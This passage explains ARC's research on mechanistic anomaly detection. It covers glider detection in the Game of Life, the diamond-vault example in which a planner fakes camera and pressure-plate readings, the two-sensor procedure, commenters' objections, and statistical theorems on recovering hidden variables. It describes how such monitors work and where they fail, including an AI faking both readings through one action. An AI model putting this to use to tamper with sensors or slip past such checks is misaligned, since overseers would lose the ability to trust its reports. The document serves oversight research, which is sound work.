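A better method, *cumulant propagation*, also keeps track of correlations between pairs of quantities and of similar relationships within larger groups. It assumes that any relationship it hasn't tracked is zero, and this can lead to impossible results. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, that the covariance of X with Y and of Y with Z is 0.9, and that the covariance of X with Z is missing. The method then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

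1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Setting such estimates to zero by hand would throw away the information that went into them. For now, then, ARC's idea of an explanation works in examples but lacks a general definition. The glider example needs only arguments that a person can check.

### An argument that fails and one that finds the glider

The most naive argument treats every cell in the grid as independent. At the start, 10% are alive. A cell is alive one step later if exactly three of its neighbours were alive, or if it was alive itself and exactly two of them were:

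0.033 + 0.10 × 0.149 = 0.048, or about 5%.

Repeating the calculation gives about 0.75% for the second step and almost nothing soon afterwards. But the calculation is right only for the first step, because after that neighbouring cells are strongly correlated, and some groups of live cells settle into debris that lasts indefinitely. A more serious problem is that the argument also implies that the two sensors are independent, so it predicts A-then-B patterns at the chance rate and doesn't explain why they occur more often.

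A better argument describes a sequence of events. The starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. The cells ahead of the glider are probably empty. If it is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps, which is forty times the chance rate but less than half the observed 0.01%. The argument omits gliders that form later, which makes the estimate too low, and underestimates the debris in their path, which makes it too high. ARC accepts these errors because the argument already identifies gliders as the cause of the pattern.

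The same argument, that five particular cells appear and nothing gets in their way, can serve as a detector. When a new A-then-B pattern occurs, a program can check the model's grid to see whether both things happened. If so, a glider caused the pattern; otherwise, it was a coincidence or had some other cause. The scientists could also read the argument and work out what a glider is, but the method is supposed to work without this step, because an explanation of a network with trillions of parameters might be too long for anyone to understand. With more complicated arguments, it is less obvious how to measure how much of a particular case they explain. ARC was tentatively optimistic about this and thought it possible at least for cumulant propagation.

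### Several causes of the same pattern

A more thorough argument would find several ways for the pattern to arise. ARC gives illustrative figures for three of them: a glider, a coincidence in which both sensors fire for unrelated reasons, and an *acorn*, a different small pattern that appears between the sensors and spreads until it sets off both. (ARC isn't sure that an acorn can really do this.)

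| Cause | Steps on which it produces the pattern | Share of all A-then-B patterns | Share of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| Coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Acorn | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

If the detector accepted everything in this list, it would count coincidences and acorns as gliders. The scientists therefore have to specify which part of the explanation they mean, using only what they observe.

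They might require the explanation to account for at least 99.9% of the pattern's frequency. The three causes together produce the pattern on 0.004101% of steps, and gliders account for only 0.004/0.004101 = 97.5% of that. Any explanation that reaches 99.9% must also include coincidences, so the detector will accept them.

It is better to ask for an explanation of the correlation, which is the amount by which the pattern exceeds the chance rate:

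P(A then B) − P(A) × P(B).

Coincidences add nothing to this quantity, because the second term subtracts them. Gliders account for 0.004/0.004001 = 99.98% of the remaining 0.004001%, so they alone now meet the 99.9% requirement. The scientists can be even more specific if they have noticed other regularities, such as the pattern being more common when there is little activity around the sensors.

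However carefully they do this, some other causes will probably remain. Even a machine that someone built inside the grid to make the scientists believe there was a glider would account for a tiny part of the correlation.

### The simplest explanation or any adequate one

ARC considered two ways to exclude the acorns. One was to rely on the simplest explanation, as it had originally hoped to do, since that explanation might leave out rare causes. But if a single short argument covered both gliders and acorns, and covering gliders alone took a longer one, the simplest explanation would include the acorns.

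The alternative is to look for any argument that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data but does not cover the new example. If there is one, the detector flags the example as possibly not a glider. For an acorn, such an argument is easy to find, because the full explanation without the part about acorns still accounts for 99.98% of the correlation. For a glider there is no such argument, because without gliders only 0.02% of the correlation is left.

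ARC chose this second method because it doesn't depend on which explanation is simplest. Even if the simplest or most accurate explanation includes tampering, one adequate explanation without it is enough to raise the alarm.

### The general rule

The Alignment Research Center states the method for a simplified case in which a regularity, such as "the diamond looks safe on camera", can occur for N separate reasons. Their probabilities on the training data are p₁, p₂, …, p_N, which sum to P. Some of these reasons are bad, such as tampering or a fake diamond. People don't know which ones are bad, only that they prepared the data carefully enough for the bad reasons to make up at most a small share ε of P.

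A set S of reasons is *plausibly good* if it accounts for nearly all of the regularity:

sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε) × P.

Each such set is a candidate for the complete list of good reasons. Now take a new input x on which the diamond looks safe, and let r_k(x) be the share of this result that is due to reason k. The score of the input is the least that any plausibly good set explains:

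score(x) = the minimum, over all plausibly good sets S, of the sum of r_k(x) over the reasons in S.

A low score means that the result may have an abnormal cause. A planner would then choose only among plans with high scores.

Suppose the training data contains only three kinds of case: nobody tries to steal the diamond (probability 0.90), a defence stops a thief (0.0999), or someone tampers with the sensors (0.0001). Let ε be 0.001, so that a plausibly good set must have a probability of at least 0.999.

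| Reasons in the set | Total | Plausibly good? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0000 | yes |
| No theft and defence | 0.9999 | yes |
| No theft and tampering | 0.9001 | no |
| Defence and tampering | 0.1000 | no |

Sets with only one reason also fall short. If the diamond looks safe on a new night because of tampering, the second set explains none of the result, so the score is 0. If it looks safe because a defence succeeded or because nobody came, both plausibly good sets include that reason, so the score is 1.

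The scores depend on ε. At 0.00005, no plausibly good set could omit tampering, so the fake would score 1. At 0.1, a set could omit defences, so the night of the successful defence would score 0. Any ε from 0.0001 up to, but not including, 0.0999 gives the right verdict on all three cases. This range exists because defences were fairly common in the training data. A kind of defence that was very rare in that data would look as suspicious as tampering, which is why ARC also wanted a method that uses two sensors.

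In this simplified case, the rule never misses a complete fake. The true set of good reasons accounts for at least 1 − ε of the regularity, so it is one of the sets over which the rule takes the minimum, even though nobody knows which one it is. The score therefore can't be higher than the share that the good reasons explain, which is zero for a complete fake. This requires that bad reasons make up no more than ε of the training data and that the explanation list them separately from the good ones. If the explanation contained a single item, "the diamond is safe or someone has faked the sensors", nobody could remove the fakes without removing the safe diamonds too.

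Xu told Filan that he expected real explanations to be a layered mess of mechanisms rather than a tidy list, with one mechanism splitting into two that then interact with a third. ARC's proposed algorithm for such cases keeps the structure of the rule. It starts from one explanation of the behaviour on clean data and forms every "sub-explanation" that keeps some of the mechanisms and ignores others. It then retains the sub-explanations that still account for 1 − ε of the behaviour. The score is again the least that any of them explains on the new input. Xu said the telltale sign is that ignoring some mechanism makes the explanation of the training data only one part in a thousand worse but leaves the new case wholly unexplained.

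### An explanation cut into special cases

The rule fails if people can divide an explanation however they like. For example, they can use any event X, such as "cell 33004 is on and cell 40092 is off", to split the argument that gliders sometimes appear and travel from A to B. One argument then says that gliders travel from A to B when X happens, and a second says that they do so when X doesn't happen. For any new example, one can find some X that is true of it but was rare in training. The second argument then covers almost all the training data but doesn't apply to the new example, so every input looks anomalous, including ordinary gliders.

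This takes very little detail. Suppose ten unrelated facts about a night at the vault, such as whether it rained and whether a delivery van came past, are each true half the time. Only one night in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 matches the new night in all ten. Such nights make up just under 0.1% of the training data, so with ε at 0.001 an explanation may leave them out.

Logic alone allows such divisions. It is valid to prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof that X implies Y never uses X. ARC therefore says that choosing a sub-explanation must resemble picking terms out of a sum rather than training a classifier, which could reject arbitrary cases.

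The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already set aside the idea of requiring the simplest argument, though this might rule out pointless divisions. It instead suggests two repairs that rely on the structure of arguments. The first is to ignore assumptions that the conclusion doesn't need. For example, the argument "It is Tuesday and nobody moves the diamond, so it stays where it is" doesn't need the part about Tuesday, so it should also count as covering a Wednesday.

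The second repair is to find one explanation first and then allow only parts of it. If the original explanation never mentions days of the week, it has no part about Tuesdays to leave out. This moves some of the difficulty to the first step, since the original explanation must not contain needless distinctions.

ARC called both repairs plausible but did not prove that either works. To do so, it would need to define exactly when an argument uses an assumption and when one argument is part of another. Both definitions depend on a general definition of a heuristic argument, which is still missing.

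### A billion small reasons

The rule can also fail when the divisions are real. ARC imagines a model with a billion mechanisms for predicting that objects stay where they are, all equally important, and sets ε to one billionth. On a new night, the diamond looks safe because of one of these mechanisms. Leaving that mechanism out loses exactly one billionth of the explanation, which the rule allows, so the night scores 0 even though nothing is wrong.

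This would happen on every ordinary night. Each plausibly good set leaves out almost nothing, but the rule can choose a different set for each input, so the omissions can add up. In the simplified case, where each result has a single reason, the rule flags the inputs whose reason has a share of ε or less. If there are N reasons, these inputs make up at most N × ε of ordinary cases. With a thousand reasons and an ε of one in a billion, at most one ordinary case in a million is a false alarm. With a billion reasons, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. Arbitrary special cases weaken the bound in the same way, by increasing N.

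For the same reason, a large set of clean data doesn't guarantee that false alarms will be rare. Xu suggested that with a million clean examples, people could flag every unseen mechanism and expect only about one false alarm in a million, as long as new examples came from the same source. That works if there are few mechanisms. If there were a billion equally common ones, a million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new example would involve an unseen one.

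ARC suggests two remedies. People could make ε smaller, so that even minor mechanisms cannot be left out. But ε must still exceed the share of tampering, so they would need correspondingly cleaner data. Alternatively, they could ask the AI for a range of plans in which the reasons the diamond looks safe occur about as often as usual. A single appearance of a one-in-a-billion mechanism would then be unremarkable, but a system that relied on tampering would keep producing the same rare reason. ARC expected such false alarms to be mild and manageable, but it has not shown that either remedy works for real networks, whose mechanisms no one has counted.

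All of these repairs assume that people already have an explanation of the model's behaviour. ARC thought that finding one would be hard and might be impossible. It hoped to identify the features a network has learned and then work backwards through the network from them. In the examples where this seemed to fail, ARC suspected that ordinary training could not find a truthful reporter either, even with correct labels, so the obstacle might not be specific to this approach. In the 2023 interview, Xu gave a one in seven chance that everything would work out roughly as planned within about five years, and he thought the most likely single outcome was that none of it would work. In 2026, ARC's overview *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported that nobody had yet turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

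## Using two sensors to separate the concept from what caused it

An explanation of why a pattern usually occurs includes how the events that cause it usually begin. In the Game of Life, the argument for the A-then-B pattern starts with five live cells that happen to be in the random starting grid. The Alignment Research Center considers a *glider gun*, a larger pattern that sends out one glider after another. These gliders travel from A to B like any other, but none of them was in the starting grid, so the usual argument doesn't apply and the detector reports an anomaly. The report is accurate, since glider guns are rare, but the scientists wanted to know whether a glider had passed.

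The vault has the same problem if thieves rarely came while people were collecting the clean data. A clever defence and a doctored camera are then equally unusual reasons for the diamond to look safe.

ARC's rule lets an explanation omit reasons that together account for at most a small share ε of the clean cases. Suppose that ε = 0.001, and that nobody comes in 0.9994 of the cases, a defence stops a thief in 0.0005, and someone tampers with the sensors in 0.0001.

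| Reasons in the explanation | Total | At least 0.999? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0000 | yes |
| No theft and defence | 0.9999 | yes |
| No theft and tampering | 0.9995 | yes |
| No theft alone | 0.9994 | yes |

Two of these explanations pass even though they leave out defence. They explain nothing on a night when a defence saved the diamond, so that night scores 0, the same as a night of tampering. An ε of 0.0003 would fix this example, but no ε can fix the case where the system has just invented the defence, because that defence has a share of zero.

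### Why one sensor cannot fix this

Filan imagined an AI that had learned to protect a diamond by building walls against robbers. One day the devil appears, and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Mark Xu told Filan that the diamond should appear on camera "for the normal reason" but be in the vault "for any reason". Winning at chess is a new way to keep the diamond in the vault, but light still travels from the diamond to the lens as it always did, so the check should apply only to how the diamond appears on camera.

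The usual reason a camera shows the diamond is that nobody tried to steal it, the diamond is safe, and light from it reached the lens. These facts all lie on the same path to the picture, and with only a camera there is no way to tell where one part of that path ends and the next begins. The Alignment Research Center concluded that this problem does not seem fixable with a single sensor.

A pressure plate under the diamond adds another causal path. Tracing the camera image backwards leads from the lens to the light to the diamond. Tracing the plate's reading backwards leads through the weight on the plate to the diamond. Before that point, the two paths share everything that happened, such as a thief staying at home. The diamond's safety is therefore the *latest common cause* of the two readings, the last point in the causal chain that still influences both sensors. ARC also calls it "the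 earliest point where their causal histories overlap", where "earliest" means the first point reached when working backwards from the sensors.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) makes a related distinction for finding faults in ordinary systems. Each hidden quantity has a measurement that nothing else in the system depends on, so a faulty measurement changes only one reading. A change in how the hidden quantity arises can affect everything downstream of it. The paper's model treats anomalies as independent. If each sensor gave a false reading on 1 night in 1,000, independent faults would affect both on only 1 night in a million. When both readings change, a change in the diamond would usually be the better explanation. But a thief who doctors both sensors deliberately makes the faults occur together, so agreement alone proves little, and ARC's method has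 to examine how the agreement came about.

Philosophers have a similar problem about what mental states represent. When someone sees a snake, the snake casts an image on the retina, and the image produces a state in the brain. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* asks what makes that state represent the snake rather than the image, which is the nearer cause. Fred Dretske's 1986 answer relied on several routes from the object to the state. If an animal can recognise a snake by sight or by sound, and can learn new signs of one, no fixed list of images and sounds matches the state, but all the routes start from the snake. For Donald Davidson, the second route runs through another person. In what he called triangulation, two people respond to an object and to each other's responses, and their thoughts are about the cause that their responses share.

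### The procedure

The Alignment Research Center proposed a way to look for this crossing point inside a predictor. Let *a* be "the camera shows the diamond undisturbed" and *b* be "the plate registers the usual weight". For a new plan on which the predictor forecasts both, consider every part of the full explanation that

1. accounts for at least 1 − ε of the tendency of *a* and *b* to occur together in the clean data;
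2. accounts for *a* under the new plan;
3. accounts for *b* under the new plan.

The test uses whichever of these partial explanations accounts for the least of the agreement between *a* and *b* under the new plan. The plan passes if even this explanation accounts for the agreement. The old rule had nothing equivalent to conditions 2 and 3, which require the explanation to include whatever new events produced each reading.

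On a night when nobody comes, the explanation must include "no theft, so the diamond is safe" and the links from the safe diamond to each sensor. Condition 1 also requires it to say that both readings vary with the diamond's state. Together, these facts imply that the readings will agree, so the night passes.

On a night when a defence stops a thief, condition 1 alone would let the explanation omit the defence, which played almost no part in the clean data. But without the defence, the explanation could not account for the picture or the weight, so conditions 2 and 3 require the explanation to include it. Once the defence has made the diamond safe, the sensors respond to the diamond in the usual way. The explanation again implies that the sensors agree, so the defence passes.

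If a robber has doctored the camera and put a stone on the plate, the explanation can attribute the picture to the doctoring and the weight to the stone. It must still include the diamond's influence on both sensors, but that influence is irrelevant when the diamond is gone. To explain why the sensors agree in this case, it would also need the fact that a robber who fakes one reading tends to fake the other. The explanation may omit this fact because it accounts for less than ε of the agreement in the clean data. The agreement is then unexplained, and the plan fails.

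In a version Xu described to Filan, a robber is coming, which never happened in training. There are five levers, each costing one dollar to flip, and the predictor forecasts the effect of flipping any of them. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, and the fourth and fifth each turn on one of the two sensors. A planner whose only goal is to have both sensors on will flip the last two levers for two dollars. Under the procedure, it has to spend three dollars on the wall. Flipping all five levers would also keep the diamond safe, but the procedure might still reject that plan, because an explanation could credit each sensor's reading to its own lever, leave out the wall, and so fail to account for the agreement between the sensors.

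The procedure may seem to require a mistake in logic. If the camera shows the diamond and the plate registers its weight, then both sensors report success, whatever the explanation leaves out. Xu acknowledged that explaining each reading without explaining both "sounds absurd", but he hoped that an explanation could contain the causes of each reading without having to include the conclusion that both sensors report success.

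Covariance shows how that might work. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of the product

(*a* − average of *a*) × (*b* − average of *b*).

This product has its own value each night, so there is something to explain even in a single case. Cumulant propagation, which tracks correlations through a computation, has separate terms for how much each quantity varies and how quantities vary together, so one can keep the terms that account for each reading and drop the term that links the two kinds of tampering. ARC thought that a correlation "on a single example" could make sense in this setting, but didn't know how far the idea would extend to other kinds of explanation.

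### A worked example

The state of the diamond has a statistical property that an attempted theft lacks. Suppose that thieves come on half of all nights and the system stops half of them. On the other nights the diamond is safe. Each sensor is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. Let *s* be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone, and let *a* and *b* be 1 when the sensors report success. The average of each reading for a given *s* is 0.01 + 0.98*s*, so

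Cov(*a*, *b*) = 0.98² × Var(*s*).

On nights with an attempted theft, the diamond is safe half the time, so the variance of *s* is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance between the two sensors' readings is 0.9604 × 0.25, or about 0.24. If someone already knows whether the diamond is safe, *s* no longer varies and only the sensors' independent errors remain, so the covariance is zero.

| What someone already knows | Covariance of camera and plate |
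|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.18 |
| A thief came | 0.24 |
| Nobody came | 0 |
| The diamond is safe | 0 |
| The diamond is gone | 0 |

A variable *screens off* two others if they become independent once someone knows its value. The diamond's state screens off the sensors from each other, but the presence of a thief doesn't. Whether a thief came accounts for 0.06 of the sensors' total covariance of 0.18, and the other 0.12 comes from variation in whether the theft succeeded on nights when a thief came.

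The camera reading also passes this test, because a fixed reading can't vary with anything. It is not a common cause, since it has no influence on the plate, but this can't be determined from the readings of two sensors alone. A second camera would help, because on nights with a thief, its reading and the plate's would still have a covariance of about 0.01 given only the first camera's reading. This is one reason theorems on hidden variables often require at least three sensors.

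### When the data contain no successful defence

Separating the thief from the diamond depends on some thieves failing. If the system stops a share *q* of them, the covariance between the two sensors' readings on nights with an attempt is 0.9604 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

| Share of thieves stopped | Covariance given an attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 |
| 10% | 0.086 |
| 1% | 0.0095 |
| 0% | 0 |

In the last row, the diamond is safe exactly when nobody tries to steal it, so both facts screen off the sensors equally well. Neither a third sensor nor any number of further nights like these can show which fact people mean.

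ARC's procedure also uses the predictor's own computation. If the predictor computes where the diamond is and derives both readings from that, "the diamond is safe" is a separate step in the computation, even though the data never distinguished it from "nobody came". A predictor trained only on these nights might not have this step. It could predict the good picture and the weight directly from the absence of a thief, and fit the data just as well without a variable for the diamond. A predictor trained on varied data about objects is more likely to have such a variable, but the procedure can't guarantee it.

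If nobody ever tries to steal the diamond and it never leaves the vault, its state does not vary and the two sensors' readings have no covariance to explain. People could create variation by taking the diamond out themselves on half the nights and recording the readings. The covariance would again be about 0.24, and the absence of a thief could not explain it because no thief came on any of the nights.

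This doesn't exclude every upstream concept, since "neither the owner nor a thief took the diamond" still fits. People could also lower the diamond through a trapdoor or let a courier borrow it. The upstream description then needs another exception for each way the diamond can leave, while "the diamond is there" remains a single condition. Making the target fact true and false in varied ways therefore helps more than repeating one way many times.

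### The concept depends on the choice of sensors

Two cameras that view the pedestal from different angles also have a latest common cause, but it comes too late in the chain because it is the visible surface of whatever is on the pedestal. If a thief leaves a glass copy there, its surface affects both cameras in the ordinary way, and their agreement passes the check. A pressure plate makes the check harder to fool because the thief must also match the weight. The cut of the glass explains the picture and the choice of material explains the weight, so the explanation can include both of these facts without including the thief's efforts to match the picture and the weight.

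Sensors can also agree because they share equipment. If a camera and a plate run on the same power supply, a power failure will switch off both, so some of their agreement will come from the electricity rather than the diamond. To point to a particular fact, people need sensors that depend on that fact but share as little as possible between that fact and their readings.

The AI may also try to improve the sensors. Filan asked whether the method would flag an AI that helped its human overseers concentrate or talk to each other, since this would change how closely their judgements agreed. Xu was unsure. As a starting point, he suggested that people could make all such improvements themselves. If they added a sixth camera to five old ones, the concept would still refer only to the original five. People could use those five to collect a new clean set that included the sixth camera, then redefine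 the concept. Replacing all the cameras at once would be riskier because people might have no reliable way to check the new ones.

### Gliders and strawberries that test the definition

In *Finding gliders in the game of life*, the Alignment Research Center considered cases where its method might disagree with ordinary judgement. For strawberries, the regularity is that a certain shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour tend to occur together. Under the method, an object counts as a strawberry if it produces these observations and every argument that explains 99.9999% of their usual correlation also applies to this object. The last column of the table is a rough guess at what people would say.

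| Case | Verdict of the method | Ordinary judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One glider passes A and a different one passes B | not a glider | same |
| A glider hits debris after A, and a new one forms nearby and reaches B | not a glider | same |
| A glider starts to fall apart, then hits more debris and recovers | probably not a glider | unclear |
| Machinery clears the debris in front of a glider | hopefully a glider | glider |
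| A robot picks a strawberry from a field | strawberry | same |
| A laboratory imitates a strawberry's look and flavour | not a strawberry | same |
| Someone sequences a strawberry's genome, synthesises a copy and grows the plant | not a strawberry | probably a strawberry |
| A machine copies a strawberry atom by atom | not a strawberry | disputed |
| A robot picks a strawberry, smashes it in transit and rebuilds it | not a strawberry | unclear |

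Several verdicts depend on details. The escorted glider is more likely to count as a glider if the scientists define gliders by the exact delay of 100 steps, because the glider's own movement still produces that delay. The glider that recovers would count if such recoveries were common enough in the training data. The laboratory imitation is ruled out as a strawberry only if people observed closely enough that few fakes passed as real in the data.

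Strawberries in the training data reached the camera because people picked and delivered them. An argument that relies on people handling strawberries carefully doesn't cover a strawberry delivered by a robot. To cover that case, the method has to separate how the strawberry arrived from what made it look and taste like a strawberry. The clever defence depends on the same step, which is unproven.

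The choice of observations explains the verdicts on the copied strawberries. A camera and a pressure plate both respond to the same diamond in the same place. A strawberry's colour and flavour come from different substances, which occur together because a strawberry plant made both. The latest common cause of these two observations is therefore earlier than the fruit itself. A copying machine reproduces both substances but could have copied only one, so the usual explanation doesn't account for why they occur together in the copy.

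Paul Christiano, who wrote the essay, first thought the verdict on the atomic copy was a bug, but came to think it was right. He compared it to asking an AI to move him from one place to another, which he thought the AI should not do by killing him and creating a perfect copy at the destination. People who think a copy with all their memories would still be them may disagree.

Whether the verdict is right depends on what people want. The owner of a particular diamond, or someone who wants to survive a journey, has a reason to care about history, but someone making jam has no such reason and would accept a strawberry from a synthesised genome. The method would be too narrow for the jam maker, although this would usually matter little while fields of strawberries remained. If the last plants had died and only the genome was left, the verdict would rule out the obvious way to bring strawberries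 back.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also proposed experiments to test such distinctions. In one, a Game of Life grid has sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75), and an agent can send in gliders from the edge. In every training example where the sensors fire 200 steps apart, a single glider sets off both. The agent could fake this pattern by sending two gliders with the right timing, but the method should lead it to clear the path for one glider instead. Another experiment uses a grid with a diamond, a pressure plate, two cameras and rocks of different colours and weights. A robot could fool the sensors by pushing rocks into place. ARC expected that training a classifier to tell real from fake would work in settings this small, but the experiments would still test whether a method based on explanations could draw the distinction without being given the answer.

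### Objections

Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center's proposal, objected that people most need an AI when they want something done in an unusual way. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if no drug has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason but can remain healthy for an unusual one. This distinction fits the two-sensor method well because people have seen many healthy and sick patients, and a blood test, a scan and the patient's own account all depend on the patient's health.

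Vaniver anticipated this answer, but doubted that it would extend to a design for a Dyson sphere, a structure that surrounds a star to collect its energy. No clean data contain a working one. People could still check familiar effects, such as whether power reaches a city for the normal reason, but not every requirement of a new design will have a familiar counterpart. Christiano said he was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this strategy. He wanted to solve cases without this kind of novelty first, since he thought they were already difficult and useful.

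The explanation describes how circuits inside the predictor produce a forecast. Another commenter, Ramana Kumar, worried that one of these circuits might resemble the concept "objects stay where they are" in training but apply to something else in a new situation. The predictor would then produce its forecast in the usual way even though the diamond was gone. Christiano could not see how this would happen unless the predictor had made a mistake, which further training could correct. He asked for a concrete case that showed what had happened to the diamond and how one explanation covered both that event and an ordinary night. Neither of them could settle the matter without a precise definition of an explanation.

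Filan raised a problem specific to the two-sensor procedure. If a capable AI decides to make the vault look safe, its decision is a common cause of both false readings. Their agreement then seems to need no coincidence, because the AI wanted both sensors to report a diamond and usually gets what it wants. Xu answered that a proper explanation has to describe how the plan works, and the AI still has to manipulate one sensor and then the other. Because the data are clean, an explanation can include the assumption that these manipulations never occur together. Xu found the area confusing and was not sure his answer was accurate. His answer is also weaker if one action, such as taking over a computer that handles both signals, can fake both readings.

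David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, described the plan's difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and related posts in 2025. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots, which no one used in the training data, to seize the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond falls back into place before it can leave the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any boundary could include this under the usual reason and still exclude tampering. He suspected that even an unfamiliar drill might set off a false alarm, while others at ARC expected trouble only in more outlandish cases. Because there was no working algorithm, he wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful.

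The two-sensor procedure gives different answers for the nanobot case depending on which regularity people choose. If they use the readings at the end of the night, the diamond is back on the plate and affects both sensors in the ordinary way, so the defence should pass. If they require the readings to stay the same all night, the plate will have registered a moment without the diamond, and the diamond won't have stayed put as undisturbed objects do. An owner who asked only for the diamond's safety would want the first test.

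Someone at ARC who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* considered false positives one of the most serious objections to anomaly detection. ARC later put more weight on another possible sign of tampering, conflicting sensor readings, which may occur when the readings are only partly faked.

In 2022, ARC mostly set aside the two-sensor procedure until it knew more about how explanations would work. Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, described its wider work on mechanistic anomaly detection as mostly on hold. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that he still expected explanations to help developers train models towards the causes of regularities. He had spent little time on the details recently because he thought the main obstacle would probably be finding the explanations at all, which he gave a less than even chance of being feasible.

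## Statistical theorems on recovering a hidden variable from several measurements

ARC's two-sensor procedure requires access to the predictor's internals and a definition of explanation that nobody has yet. Statisticians have proved narrower theorems about when the readings of several sensors determine a hidden variable, without labels or any view of the mechanism behind the readings. They call an unknown quantity *identifiable* if different values of it always produce different distributions of readings. The theorems assume exact knowledge of the distribution of readings, as if from unlimited data, so if a quantity isn't identifiable, more readings of the same kind won't determine it.

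### Counting unknowns and equations

In a *latent class model*, each night belongs to one of a few hidden classes, such as "diamond safe" and "diamond gone", and the sensors err independently within each class. With two classes, each yes-or-no sensor has two unknown rates, which are how often it reports success when the diamond is safe and how often when it is gone. The share of safe nights is also unknown, so R sensors bring 2R + 1 unknowns. Each of the 2^R combinations of readings has a frequency that can be observed, but the frequencies must add up to 1, so there are 2^R − 1 equations.

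| Sensors | Unknowns | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two sensors are not enough to determine how accurate each one is. Suppose that the camera and the plate both report success on 41% of nights, both report failure on 41%, and disagree in each direction on 9%. If the diamond is safe on half the nights, exactly these frequencies could arise with each sensor right 90% of the time, with the camera always right and the plate right 82% of the time, or with the plate always right and the camera right 82% of the time.

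Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because some of them may repeat what others already imply. In one model with three classes and four yes-or-no sensors, there are 14 unknowns and 15 equations, yet infinitely many solutions fit. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, dealt with this by building on a theorem of Joseph Kruskal's about tables with three variables. They proved that p yes-or-no sensors are generally enough to identify a model with r classes if

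p ≥ 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three sensors therefore suffice for two classes, and five suffice for three or four classes.

The solution is unique only up to the names of the classes. Swapping "safe" and "gone" and changing every rate to match leaves the predicted readings the same. The theorem also assumes that people know how many classes there are. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, such as a sensor that doesn't respond to the diamond at all. They have measure zero, so rates chosen at random have no chance of being an exception.

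### Two tests in two populations

Two sensors can be enough if people use them under two sets of conditions. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) considered two medical tests given to two groups of people, with the disease more common in one group. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are six unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. Each group's results supply three equations, for a total of six.

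They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data came from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people in a study at a Missouri sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These error rates were close to those from another study, which gave both tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture and found that the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

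This comparison included only people with the disease, so it couldn't check the estimated rate of false alarms. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their own tests measure the skin's reaction to tuberculin, which people can have without being ill. The two tests may therefore agree because of this reaction rather than the disease.

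Latent class models are now routinely used to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. According to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a pig disease, the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating tests, though the estimates depend somewhat on the choice of model.

At the vault, the two populations could be a quiet season and a season with many thieves. The method requires the camera's error rates to be the same in both, but if thieves tamper with the camera, it will be wrong more often in the second season.

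### A sensor's accuracy from three covariances

With three sensors, a short calculation gives their accuracies. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended a method that *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) had introduced for ranking classifiers. Score each report of success as +1 and each report of failure as −1. (This makes covariances four times as large as scores of 1 and 0 do.) Let πᵢ be the accuracy of sensor i, averaged over the two classes, and let b be the share of nights on which the diamond is safe minus the share on which it is gone. If the errors are independent, the covariance of sensors i and j is

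cᵢⱼ = vᵢ × vⱼ, where vᵢ = √(1 − b²) × (2πᵢ − 1).

Each covariance is a product of one number per sensor, so the other two sensors cancel out of the ratio

v₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose that the diamond is safe on half the nights, so b = 0, and that the vault has a camera, a plate and a laser beam across the pedestal. The covariance is 0.72 between camera and plate, 0.54 between camera and laser, and 0.48 between plate and laser. For the camera,

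v₁² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81,

so v₁ = 0.9 and the camera's accuracy is (1 + 0.9)/2 = 95%. The same steps give 90% for the plate and 80% for the laser, although nobody has looked inside the vault. The square root could also be −0.9, which would make the camera right only 5% of the time. This is the solution with the names swapped. Jaffe and colleagues exclude it by assuming that more than half of the sensors do better than chance.

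If nobody knows b, it can be found from the average product of all three sensors' deviations from their means. When the diamond is safe on 80% of nights, the three v's are 0.72, 0.64 and 0.48, and this average is −0.332. Dividing it by the product of the v's gives α = −1.5, and then

b = −α / √(4 + α²) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6,

or 80% minus 20%. With n nights of data, the errors in these estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

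### When the errors are not independent

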